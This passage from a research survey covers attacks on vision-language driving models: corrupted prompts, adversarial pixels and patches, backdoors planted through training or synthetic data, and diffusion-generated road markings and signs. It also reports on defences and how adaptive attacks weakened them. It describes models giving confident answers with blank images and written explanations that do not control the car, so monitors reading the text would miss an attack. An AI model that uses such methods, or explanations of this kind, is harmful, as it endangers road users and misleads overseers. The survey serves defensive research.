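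The closest evidence for models trained to drive concerns typed text. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo by corrupting the written instruction with random capital letters, scrambled words and wrong characters. Such errors could arise when a car converts a passenger's speech to text. The attacker could not add new instructions, and the camera images stayed the same.

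The closed-loop tests used 50 simulated clips built from recordings of real drives, with a new random corruption each time the model ran. An attack on the trajectory counted as successful if the car's average distance from the recorded path over several consecutive steps exceeded that of an undisturbed run by more than a set margin. These attacks succeeded in 72 per cent of the clips with Alpamayo 1 and 48 per cent with Alpamayo 1.5. The content of the explanations changed substantially in 48 to 62 per cent of clips with Alpamayo 1 and 40 to 44 per cent with Alpamayo 1.5.

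The abstract's higher figure of 89 per cent comes from tests on stored scenes, where the attacker could try many corruptions and needed only one to change the explanation. An attacker could not make repeated attempts at the same moment against a car on the road. The closed-loop rates may also include some chance successes, because two undisturbed runs of the same clip can differ and the method searches for any stretch with a large enough difference.

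Teymoorianfard and colleagues also gave the models clearly written malicious instructions, which both versions largely ignored. This is almost the reverse of the result for GPT-4o, where the attack's effect came mostly from the meaning of the words. One possible explanation is that Alpamayo's training prompts varied little, so it learned to disregard their meaning, while unfamiliar characters still disrupted its calculations. If so, a driving model of this kind may resist signs with written commands. But typed text and text in an image reach the model by different routes, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues left attacks through the camera to future work. No result described here shows how Alpamayo would respond to a sign like those in CHAI.

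Some corrupted instructions made Alpamayo's explanations much longer, and its response time grew in proportion to their length. An attacker might achieve the same effect with a sign. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a robot's surroundings that prolongs the model's reasoning without necessarily changing its conclusion. In a car, a delay of half a second may make an otherwise correct answer too late to prevent a crash.

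### Pixel patterns, patches and backdoors

Vision-language models process images with neural networks, so attackers can also use the older methods that alter pixels. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes its method, ADvLM, as the first such attack designed for vision-language driving models. Unlike an attack on a detector, it has to work when the same image accompanies differently worded questions, so ADvLM optimises the pixel changes over a collection of prompts. It also optimises them over the frames that most influence the model's answers. The attack reduced the models' scores by 16.97 per cent when the attacker had access to the model's internals and by 7.49 per cent when the attacker did not.

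*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies attacks made without access to the target model's internals. A driving model may first list objects, then predict their movements and finally choose an action. An attack that corrupts only one step may fail because a later step corrects the error, so this method aims to disrupt the whole chain. It uses a surrogate vision-language model to identify the most dangerous error for a given scene, such as interpreting a busy junction as clear, and then searches for pixel changes that make the target model more likely to make that error. The method outperformed earlier attacks by an average of 13.43 per cent, but this figure doesn't show how often a car would make a dangerous decision.

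A visible patch would be easier to deploy on a road than a change to every pixel, but it may have less influence on a model that considers the whole scene. Burbano and colleagues tested a conventional adversarial patch against LLaVA-1.6 in the drone landing task, with full access to the model. A patch covering 5.5 per cent of the image produced the attacker's answer in 10 per cent of cases, and one covering 64 per cent did so in 40 per cent. Their readable signs did far better in the same task, but against different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that words are always stronger than patterns.

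The variety of designs should also make such attacks harder to transfer between systems. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) cites surveys that identify more than 20 driving architectures with different sensors, encoders and language models. But many systems reuse the same few open encoders or language models, so a pattern that exploits a shared component could work on several of them. The flow-matching attack on SimLingo described earlier, for example, needed access only to the vision component.

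In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the training data so that some examples pair a chosen trigger, such as an ordinary object, with a dangerous action. The trained model drives normally until the trigger appears. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) cites two studies of this threat to driving models, one on physical backdoors and one on triggers that look like natural reflections. A physical trigger needs no fine detail, so distance and printing should weaken it less than they weaken an optimised pattern.

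The main obstacle for the attacker is getting the examples into the training data. This is hard when a company collects and checks all its own data, but a company that adapts an open model also inherits any backdoor planted during that model's training. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If the trigger appears by chance in one frame in a million, a test on 100,000 frames has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

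### Fluent answers without a picture

Vision-language models can also give unfounded answers when nobody attacks them. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on DriveBench, a benchmark of about 20,500 questions on what is happening around a car, what will happen next and what the car should do. The models answered the questions with clear images, with images degraded in 15 ways (for example, by fog, darkness or a failed camera) and with completely black images.

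The table shows the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving. With three options, random guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

| Model | Clear images (%) | Black images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.0 |
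| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

On DriveBench, people scored 93.3 per cent with clear images. Four of the seven models did about as well without a picture as with one. They could partly guess the answer from the question, which gave the object's position in the image and the camera that had recorded it. Giving the most common answer also helped, because in the dataset DriveBench draws on, going straight was correct for 78.6 per cent of questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions to reduce this advantage, but a model trained on such data may still default to the usual answer.

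The pattern was similar for open-ended questions. On planning, GPT-4o scored 75.8 out of 100 with clear images and 73.2 with black images. Another language model graded the answers and gave credit for coherent explanations as well as correctness, so a fluent but made-up answer could score highly.

Degraded images lowered people's scores considerably but barely affected most models. The results with black images suggest that this was because many of the models' answers depended little on the picture, rather than because the models were robust. Models seldom raised the problem unprompted, but when a question mentioned the damage to the image, several acknowledged that they couldn't tell, and GPT-4o's accuracy in darkness fell by 13 percentage points.

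If an attack partly blinds a camera, a confident description from the model would give no warning of the damage. DriveBench tested models from 2024 or earlier by asking them questions about single images, which is different from driving. Its results are a reason to test newer models with the pictures removed, but they don't show that newer models fail in the same way.

### Driving without looking

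In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on models that plan trajectories. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL on about 50,000 samples from real drives and withheld a different kind of information from each. Besides images, the models could receive text describing the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal. Some versions also learned to write out their reasoning before the plan. The scores, out of 100, are for plans three seconds ahead. In the closed-loop tests, the simulated car followed its own plan while the other traffic replayed a recording.

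| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and navigation data, reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and navigation data | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and navigation data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The version with no images drove as well as the others by these measures. It had learned to continue the car's existing motion towards the goal, which is usually right over three seconds. The scores don't show the rare moments when this is wrong, such as when a pedestrian steps out. A second model gave the same result, and reinforcement learning meant to strengthen the link between reasoning and planning did not restore that link.

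A model whose plans barely depend on the camera would resist an adversarial sign or patch, but it might also fail to brake for a pedestrian. Good results against camera attacks are therefore meaningful only if the model also responds to real changes in the scene.

The weakness extends to the car's motion data. When Song and colleagues added a false sideways speed equal to 10 per cent of the car's actual speed, the planned end point moved by an average of 5.9 metres, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. They then mirrored the car's recent path, so that a merge from the left looked like one from the right. The planned path switched sides too, but the written reasoning still supported the correct manoeuvre in every output they inspected. Falsifying a car's motion data would be harder for an attacker than putting up a sign, but a faulty sensor could cause the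 same kind of error.

### Whether the stated reason controls the car

Companies present written explanations as a way to understand why a car acted as it did, which works only if the explanation influences the trajectory or at least describes it accurately. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models by rewriting their explanations before the trajectory was complete. They compared the effect of these rewrites with the effects of a harmless paraphrase and of blanking the cameras.

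Changing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's explanation shifted the model's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing the explanation did. Blanking the cameras shifted the path by 3.28 metres, so the explanation had some influence, but much less than the images. Removing the explanation affected AutoVLA, a research model, more than changing the decision in it, which suggests that the explanation's content mattered little.

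The group also checked whether unaltered explanations matched the path. When AutoVLA's explanation described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, this happened in 71 of 155, no better than chance. The measure may underestimate how often Alpamayo's explanations match its paths, because a car that moves left around a parked lorry often returns to the middle of its lane, and a bend in the road can put the end point on either side. AutoVLA's explanations and paths may match simply because both follow the driving instruction it receives.

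*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion, describing the reasoning as decorative. It inserted explanations calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration into the same scene, and the trajectories remained nearly identical as long as the model had images or motion data. The results for Alpamayo 1.5 suggest that this conclusion is too strong for at least one model, though both studies found that explanations control the car much less than their wording implies.

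The driving model's design therefore affects what an injected sign can do. In DriveLM, the command is text, so a sign that changes the text changes the manoeuvre. In a model like Alpamayo, a sign might alter the explanation but barely change the trajectory. Teymoorianfard and colleagues saw something similar when they tested corrupted prompts on Alpamayo 1 using stored scenes. Successful attacks on its explanations left the collision rate about the same or slightly lower, whereas successful attacks on its trajectory raised the rate by 5.8 percentage points to 15.6 per cent.

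The opposite case, in which the car leaves its proper path while its explanation remains reassuring, is more dangerous because a safety driver or monitoring program that relies on the text would miss the attack. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) assembles 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 to test monitors that compare the two. Such a monitor can detect a contradiction, but not an attack that misleads both outputs in the same way, because the outputs will still agree.

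## Generative models as tools for making attacks and tests

Generative models can also produce images and traffic situations that make a driving system fail. Attackers and testers search for these in much the same way, but a developer can inspect the target model, which an outside attacker usually can't.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise in each version. After t steps, the value of a pixel is:

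xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × n

Here x₀ is the original value, n is the noise, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise builds up. If x₀ is 0.5, n is 1.0 and aₜ is 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0.

To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the software solves the equation for the original value, x₀. If the network estimates the noise in the example at 0.9, x₀ is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8, or about 0.58. The software then mixes this estimate with less noise than before, and the network estimates the noise again in the slightly cleaner image. Early steps determine the layout of the scene, and later ones add the detail. A text prompt or a plan of the road can guide the network at every step.

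An attacker adds a second objective, the target model's error. Because each step is a calculation, software can trace the error back through the steps and work out which change to the starting point would increase it:

minimise E(f(G(z + δ))) + λ × D(G(z + δ)) over small δ

Here, z is a compressed version of a real scene, δ is the attacker's change to it, G is the steps that turn the result into an image, and f is the target model. E is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants, and D is low when the image fits a description such as "a wet road". λ sets the balance between E and D.

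The generator produces every candidate image, so the candidates tend to look like photographs, although large changes can still warp buildings or cars. Attacks differ in which steps of the generation process they alter. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) includes one attack on detectors that acts at the last step and another that acts at every step.

### Shadows and wet roads that change the map

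Some driving systems draw a map of the lanes and road edges from camera images as they drive. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used guided diffusion to look for road surfaces that cause errors in this map (*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*). They had full access to their target, MapTR, a research model that turns images from six cameras into an overhead map.

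The group tested two kinds of attack, hiding real road boundaries and adding false ones, on 100 recorded scenes each. The generator redrew each scene while keeping the true road layout fixed. In some versions, a text description also steered the changes towards shadows or a wet surface. For comparison, the group ran projected gradient descent on the pixels and an existing attack that uses a patch beside the road. A simple planner then chose a path from each map.

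| Attack | Hiding: fall in boundaries detected (%) | Hiding: path leaves the road (%) | Adding: change in boundaries per scene | Adding: path stops early or swerves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion | 57.7 | 52 | +1.88 | 33 |
| Gradient descent on pixels | 72.0 | 55 | −1.82 | 25 |
| Roadside patch | 19.2 | 39 | −0.06 | 5 |

Guided diffusion reduced the average number of detected boundaries from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene. Pixel noise hid more boundaries but could not add false ones, probably because a false boundary needs a coherent line and noise mostly breaks lines up. Steering the diffusion towards shadows or wet roads did little to weaken the attack. Detections fell by 57.7 per cent with shadows and 53.8 per cent with wet roads, and the number of added boundaries rose slightly, to 2.10 and 2.15 per scene respectively.

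The abstract also reports that the attack corrupted 96 per cent of planned trajectories. That measure counts a trajectory as corrupted if the planner's cost for it rises at all. The share of paths that leave the road is more informative, because even the much weaker roadside patch scored 95 per cent on the corruption measure.

MapTR was an easy target. It missed at least one boundary or lane divider in 97.5 per cent of 6,008 unaltered samples, though most of these errors were minor. When Wang and colleagues picked out 150 of the worst samples, the planned path left the road in up to 28 per cent of cases, depending on the group, even without an attack. The main results also lack a control in which the generator redrew scenes without an attack, so the redrawing itself may have caused some of the lost boundaries.

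The group then fed the altered images to VAD, an end-to-end driving model that had not been used in the search. The hiding images shifted its planned path by an average of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.46 metres for pixel noise. For false boundaries, the two attacks were almost equal, at about 0.45 and 0.44 metres. The attack therefore transferred to VAD, but it shifted the path only slightly more than pixel noise did.

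Two vision-language models, not people, judged whether the images looked real. They accepted as real 80 and 84 per cent of the diffusion images, 97 and 99 per cent of the originals, and at most 9 per cent of the images with patches. They ranked the attacks in the same order, but agreed on individual images only slightly more often than they would by chance. As the previous section showed, such models can give confident answers that depend little on the image, so these rates are weak evidence of what a driver would notice.

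The only outdoor test was a small trial on a closed private road. Two team members copied the rough outlines of the patterns in chalk, and MapTR processed video from a camera on a car's roof. In the hiding test, the lane divider disappeared from the map, but both road boundaries, the intended targets, remained. In the other test, the map gained a false pedestrian crossing and a fragment of a false boundary. The team compared the chalked road with a clean one, not with one that had arbitrary chalk marks, and the light differed from that in the images used to search for the patterns. The trial therefore shows that marks on a road can disrupt MapTR, but not that guided diffusion is needed to find such marks.

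### Patches that look like street art

An attacker can place a generated pattern more easily as graffiti or advertising than by changing the look of a whole road. An early method, which *MAGIC* (2024) summarises, prompted a text-to-image model for a stop sign but removed some of the sign's features, such as the lettering, from the prompt. Detectors still recognised some of the resulting pictures as stop signs. The method relied on the prompt alone and did not use the detector's response to guide the generator.

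Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, added guidance from the detector in a method called DiffSign. DiffSign is an appearing attack, because the picture is meant to look to people like something other than a sign while the car detects one. Without this guidance, the success rate for stop signs fell from over 80 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

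The group pasted each method's pictures into 1,000 street and background images and tested eight detectors on the results. They also showed pictures to 121 people and asked whether each contained a real stop sign and whether it was likely to appear in daily life. SIB, which appeared in the earlier tests on commercial cars, optimises individual pixels.

| Picture | Detectors report a stop sign (%) | People see a real stop sign (%) | People think it likely in daily life (%) |
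|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine stop sign | – | 90 | – |
| Prompt only, without the word "STOP" | 15.3 | 26 | 18 |
| Prompt only, with the word | 45.8 | 68 | 63 |
| SIB | 17.0 | 21 | 12 |
| DiffSign | 82.7 | 21 | 41 |

SIB misled the detector it was designed for in 98.6 per cent of images but rarely worked on other detectors. DiffSign worked about as well on other detectors as on the one it was designed for, with success rates from 42 to 100 per cent. One likely reason is that it preserves broad features that many detectors use, whereas a pixel search exploits the quirks of one model. In a separate test, people relied most on a sign's lettering, while detectors relied more on its shape and colour.

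This also makes the error less clear-cut. A real stop sign that someone has painted over is still a stop sign, and a cautious detector should report it. Some of DiffSign's success may come from this tolerance for altered signs, which a manufacturer could not remove without making the car miss damaged signs.

The pictures are also more conspicuous than the word "natural" suggests. Most participants did not think DiffSign's pictures were likely to appear in daily life, though far more accepted them than accepted SIB's. But the participants were studying still images and answering questions about them. A driver who passes an odd poster may not think about it, and someone who finds it odd may not report it.

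Outdoors, the patches worked in 83.3 per cent of video frames on average, but the stop-sign version worked in only 47.8 per cent at night. Ma and colleagues also had two commercial cars driven past patches that imitated a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign, with ten passes for each arrangement. The cars displayed the false sign on 97 per cent of passes. Hiding attacks mostly failed on four commercial cars, and this difference fits the earlier calculation for appearing attacks, although the cars and patterns were different. The account of the test mentions no passes with an ordinary picture of similar shape and colour, which would have shown how easily these cars mistake such pictures for signs.

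The group recorded what the cars displayed, not whether they slowed down. In simulation, a car stopped for the DiffSign patch in all ten runs and never for the other methods' patches, which it detected too late.

### A language model that invents dangerous traffic

Developers can use guided diffusion to test their own models. They can also apply the same principle to traffic: a generative model generates a plausible situation, and a search makes it harder. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built such a system, ScenGE, in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*.

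The process starts with a description of a harmless scene, such as a car driving straight on. Software retrieves relevant entries from a collection of 27 driving regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 common types of pre-crash situation. A language model uses them to propose one threat, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. The model specifies who or what the threat is, where it starts and how it moves, and a template turns this into code for the CARLA simulator.

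The second stage adds ten other vehicles and selects the four whose movements matter most to the test car and the threat. It then adjusts part of each one's path. In effect, the search tries to:

minimise λ₁ × (distance to the test car) + λ₂ × (distance from the line of sight) + λ₃ × (abruptness of movement)

The first term moves vehicles closer to the test car, leaving it less room to swerve. The second moves vehicles into the line between the test car and the threat. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of the test car and four metres to the right. A van 10 metres straight ahead is about two metres from the line of sight, so shifting it two metres to the right blocks the view of the pedestrian. The third term keeps the movements smooth enough to be believable.

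Liu and colleagues generated 800 scenes from eight basic situations and tested three driving models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The models crashed in 82.0 per cent of the scenes on average, about seven percentage points more than the 75.1 per cent for ChatScene, the best of five rival methods. The advertised improvement of 31.96 per cent is the difference in percentage points from the average of all five rivals, four of which were much weaker.

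Adjusting six vehicles caused fewer crashes than adjusting two. The group suspects that the visible chaos made the test car drive more cautiously.

LMDrive, a vision-language driving model with cameras and LiDAR, coped much better than the three simpler drivers, so the 82 per cent crash rate partly reflects how limited those drivers were. LMDrive scored 87.7 out of 100 on undisturbed routes, 83.7 with the threat alone and 80.4 with the adjusted traffic. The margins of error are about two to six points, so chance may explain part of the decline.

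The group then retrained one of those drivers on ScenGE's scenes and tested it on two unseen routes per situation, where it crashed in 3.1 per cent of scenes. The text gives this figure as a reduction, but the table lists it as the rate after training and has no figure for the same driver beforehand. The average crash rate of 82 per cent in the main test suggests a large improvement, and the low final rate suggests that a competent driver could have avoided most of these crashes. The retrained driver's overall score, which also counts progress along the route, was 0.947 out of 1, so it was not avoiding crashes simply by standing still.

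Training on ChatScene's scenes gave a crash rate of 4.3 per cent. With 160 test scenes, each run once, the difference between ScenGE and ChatScene would be about two crashes, so the evidence that training on difficult scenes helps is stronger than the evidence that ScenGE is better than ChatScene.

Two checks went beyond simulation. On recorded images of risky situations, the retrained model planned paths 21.7 per cent closer to the ones real drivers had taken, which suggests better driving but doesn't measure safety. On a closed road, the group staged two of the generated situations 15 times each with an unidentified automated vehicle. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian in 11 of 15 runs and didn't change course for a scooter in 9 of 15. These are system-level failures of a real vehicle, but the account doesn't give the speeds and distances needed to tell whether the vehicle could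 have stopped in time.

In a survey, 30 licensed drivers rated ScenGE's scenes 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility. A plausible scene may still be extremely rare, so ScenGE's crash rates can't predict how often a car would crash on the road. ScenGE also doesn't tamper with sensor data, so a car that passes its tests could still fail in front of an adversarial patch.

### What world models add

ScenGE relies on a conventional simulator, whose graphics look different from camera images. Developers can instead reconstruct a scene from a recorded drive. The reconstruction looks realistic as long as the simulated car stays near the original route. But if the recorded car passed a parked truck on the right and the simulated car passes it on the left, the recording has no images of the side of the truck now in view. Waymo says the resulting images break down, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) also criticises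 reconstructions for depending on the original recording.

A world model generates the views missing from a recording, so the car in a closed-loop test can leave the recorded route. Waymo uses its world model to simulate what would have happened if its car had driven on instead of giving way. NVIDIA shows its Alpamayo 1 model driving through a scene generated entirely in real time. Developers can also start from reconstructed scenes and generate variations in weather, lighting and rare events, as NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes.

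Waymo's model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into matching camera and LiDAR data, which gives testers scenes from places where Waymo has never driven. But a dashcam doesn't measure distance, so the model has to infer the LiDAR points from what such scenes usually look like. Testers can use the result to see how the car responds to a snowy pass in Norway, but not how a real sensor would respond to a mirror, a laser or an unusual surface, unless the generator has learned those effects.

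### Artefacts and missing scenes

A car may fail in a generated scene because of a flaw in the images, such as a sign whose lettering changes from frame to frame. Waymo acknowledges that it is harder to keep quality stable in longer simulations. Even if such artefacts rarely cause failures, those failures can outnumber the genuine ones. If a car would really fail in 0.1 per cent of 10,000 scenes and artefacts caused failures in another 1 per cent, engineers would see about 110 failures, only 10 of them genuine. They would have to check each one, for example by finding similar real footage or staging the scene on a test track.

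Missing scenes are harder to notice because they produce no failure to investigate. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and lists poor generalisation to under-represented data among the common limitations. This is a problem because the main purpose of these tools is to produce rare events.

DiffSign's image generator had been trained on few Chinese speed limit signs, and attacks on them initially succeeded in only 14.6 per cent of images, compared with 82.2 per cent for stop signs. Giving the generator a genuine sign as a starting point raised the rate to 82.5 per cent, which showed that the low figure was due to the generator's limited training rather than the detector's strength. A tester who had only the first result might have wrongly concluded that the car recognised speed limit signs more reliably than stop signs.

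Generated scenes may also lack the fine detail of an adversarial pattern. If the generator redraws an adversarial sticker as a plain smudge, much as purification is meant to do, the simulated car will pass a test that the real car might fail.

Developers can measure some of these problems by generating a copy of a real drive, running the same perception model on both versions and comparing the detections object by object. Waymo's announcement includes no such comparison. According to EVMagz, Wayve says its GAIA-3 model cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests about fivefold, and that early internal tests brought simulated performance closer to real driving. An outsider can't tell from "closer" how large the remaining gap is, or whether it is larger for rare scenes than for ordinary ones.

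Wang and colleagues recorded their own driving footage and found that MapTR made the same kinds of error in real scenes with strong shadows as in the generated scenes, including missing and invented boundaries. This makes it less likely that the generated failures were all artefacts, but the evidence is limited because the group did not match generated scenes to real ones and count how often MapTR's errors agreed.

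### Hidden triggers in synthetic training data

Developers also train driving models on generated scenes, as in ScenGE's retraining, and an attacker could use those scenes to plant a backdoor. The attacker could alter the generated files before training, as with any other data, or tamper with the generator so that it produces examples that pair a trigger with a wrong action.

Tampering with the generator would work only if the generated data both showed the trigger and taught the model the wrong response to it. Suppose a developer gives the generator a road plan that includes a pedestrian, and uses the same plan as the correct answer in training. If a corrupted generator leaves out the pedestrian whenever a certain poster appears, the model is trained on an empty road labelled as occupied, which may confuse it but doesn't teach it to ignore people. To teach it that, the generator would have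 to draw a pedestrian beside the poster who is absent from the plan, so that the model learns to treat a visible person there as empty road. If the model learns from rewards in a simulator instead, the attacker would have to corrupt the rewards or the simulated consequences.

The number of poisoned examples would grow with the generator's output, without any further action by the attacker. If one scene in 1,000 contained the trigger and the wrong label, a developer who generated five million scenes would create 5,000 poisoned examples. The risk also extends beyond the company that built the generator, because NVIDIA and others offer simulation tools that any developer can adopt.

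The backdoor experiments described earlier altered the training data directly, so they don't test whether a trigger would pass from a corrupted world model into a car. An ordinary poster used as a trigger would be more likely than a fine pattern to survive when the generator redraws the scene. A developer could run a separately trained detector on the generated images and compare its results with the labels, but a detector trained on the same synthetic data might have learned the same error.

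## How well defences hold up when tested

Developers can train a model to withstand adversarial inputs, clean up its input, or check its data for signs of an attack. Many of these defences looked strong when first published but much weaker after other researchers attacked them. The early tests often used attacks designed for an undefended model, or attacks poorly adapted to the defence.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

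Suppose a developer slightly blurs every camera image before it reaches the perception model. Adversarial patterns that depend on fine detail stop working, so the blur looks like a good defence. But an attacker who knows about it can include it in the search for a pattern:

maximise E[L(θ, G(x + δ), y)] over all δ in S

The symbols mean the same as before, except that G is the defence (here, the blur) and E is the average over any random choices the defence makes. The search now finds coarser patterns that survive blurring. Researchers call such an attack adaptive.

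Even if a manufacturer keeps its defence secret, anyone can buy the car and observe how it responds to test patterns, as McAfee's researchers did. If a defence works only while it stays secret, one leak could expose every car that uses it.

Even a thorough adaptive test gives only an upper limit on how well the defence would do against the strongest attacker, because a better search may find attacks that the test missed.

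### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked images. Mądry's group wrote this as:

minimise E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)] over θ, where max covers all δ in S

For each batch of images, the software searches for changes that raise the loss, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. If the search takes ten steps, each adjustment needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

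The main weakness is that the developer has to choose the permitted set S in advance. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists results for models trained against different kinds of change. The table shows the percentage of images the models classified correctly from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Changes used in training | No attack | Small change to each pixel | Limited total change | Slight warping |
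|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to each pixel | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Limited total change | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Slight warping | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Changes that look small to people | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |

Each model did best against the changes it had trained on, but still failed on about half the images. The model trained on warped images had almost no resistance to changes in pixel values. Training on a broader range of changes gave more even protection, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images and against the attacks that the specialised models had trained on. A driving model trained against printed patches may also gain little protection against shadows or projected images, although these tests did not use road scenes.

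Generative models can help by supplying more training images. Nie and colleagues mention a comparison in which diffusion models worked best for this.

### What a certificate promises

A certified patch defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's output, wherever the patch is placed. The proof also covers adaptive attacks, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker designs the patch.

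One way to obtain such a proof is to classify many narrow strips of an image separately and take the most common label. Suppose an image is 100 columns wide and the classifier labels 100 overlapping strips, each ten columns wide. The strips start one column apart, and those that reach the right edge continue at the left. A patch five columns wide touches at most 14 strips. If the classifier labels 70 strips as a stop sign and 30 as a speed limit sign, the patch can change at most 14 labels, so the stop sign still leads by at least 56 to 44. For this image, the proof covers patches up to ten columns wide, which touch at most 19 strips. A patch 11 columns wide touches 20 and could force a tie.

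The protection reduces accuracy on ordinary scenes because each vote uses only a tenth of the image. For some correct answers, the vote margin is also too small for certification. A fair evaluation therefore has to report the accuracy on unaltered images, the share of images with a correct and certified answer, and the patch size. Computing time also matters, since a camera that records 20 frames a second would need 2,000 classifications a second in this example.

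A patch also takes up more of the image as the car approaches. A camera with a 90-degree view covers a width of 40 metres at a distance of 20 metres, so a poster one metre wide fills 2.5 per cent of the image width. At 5 metres, it fills 10 per cent. A certificate for patches up to 5 per cent of the width would stop applying to this poster within 10 metres. For a pattern covering the 2.5-metre rear of a lorry, it would stop applying within 25 metres, where the car may still need to brake.

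Other certificates rely on a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of an image. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that the diffusion-based versions need thousands of copies per input and cover only small changes to the image. For one camera at 20 frames a second, even 1,000 copies per frame would mean 20,000 model runs a second, which makes this approach impractical in a car.

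### Purification with a diffusion model

Nie and colleagues' DiffPure method adds noise to an image, using the formula in the previous section, and then removes it with a diffusion model. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, the adversarial change is 0.06, and DiffPure adds noise until aₜ is 0.9. The adversarial change shrinks slightly to √0.9 × 0.06 = 0.057, while the noise has a typical size of √0.1 = 0.32, more than five times as large. When the diffusion model removes the noise, it should remove most of the adversarial pattern too. DiffPure must add enough noise to mask the pattern without destroying the sign the car needs to recognise.

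DiffPure needs no knowledge of the attack and no retraining of the classifier. In the original tests on CIFAR-10, a classifier with DiffPure got about 71 per cent of attacked images right, compared with 65 per cent for the best adversarially trained model of the same design that used no extra data. Against the three kinds of change in the table above, a classifier with DiffPure scored 70.0, 70.9 and 55.0 per cent. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that the method was too slow for real-time use and couldn't correct changes in colour. The second limit matters for attacks that shine coloured light on a sign.

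One of their own results gave a reason for caution, because accuracy under attack fell from about 71 to 40 per cent when the denoising process used much less randomness. Randomness can make a defence more robust, but it can also just make the gradients noisy, so that a weak search misses an attack that exists.

### How better attacks changed the result

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) tested the diffusion-based defence DiffPure with projected gradient descent averaged over the defence's random choices, instead of the standard set of attacks. This raised the attack success rate by about 17 percentage points. Kang, Song and Li (2023) designed DiffAttack, which also disturbs the intermediate denoising steps, and report that it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 per cent compared with earlier attacks.

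In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) then ran a longer search of 200 steps, with 20 random purifications at each step. The table compares their result with earlier ones for the same defence and the same limit on pixel changes. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 90 per cent throughout.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Attack with approximate gradients | 81.4 |
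| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 71.3 |
| Two attacks from 2023 | 53.5 and 51.1 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 45.8 |

DiffPure hardly changed between these tests, so most of the decline must come from better attacks. Li and colleagues also tested a version with less randomness, which scored 41.2 per cent. The gap between the two versions was less than five points, down from about 31 in the original tests. Much of DiffPure's apparent advantage therefore seems to have come from attacks that worked poorly against noise. Li and colleagues then retrained the diffusion model to remove adversarial patterns, which improved accuracy under attack by an average of 4.4 per cent.

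Kassis and colleagues found errors in the code that earlier researchers had used to calculate gradients through the diffusion model that purifies images. For example, rounding made the forward and backward calculations use slightly different time steps. They also argue that an attack with correct gradients steers the denoising so that the purified image contains a new adversarial pattern. With correct gradients, the extra features of specialised attacks such as DiffAttack made those attacks less effective.

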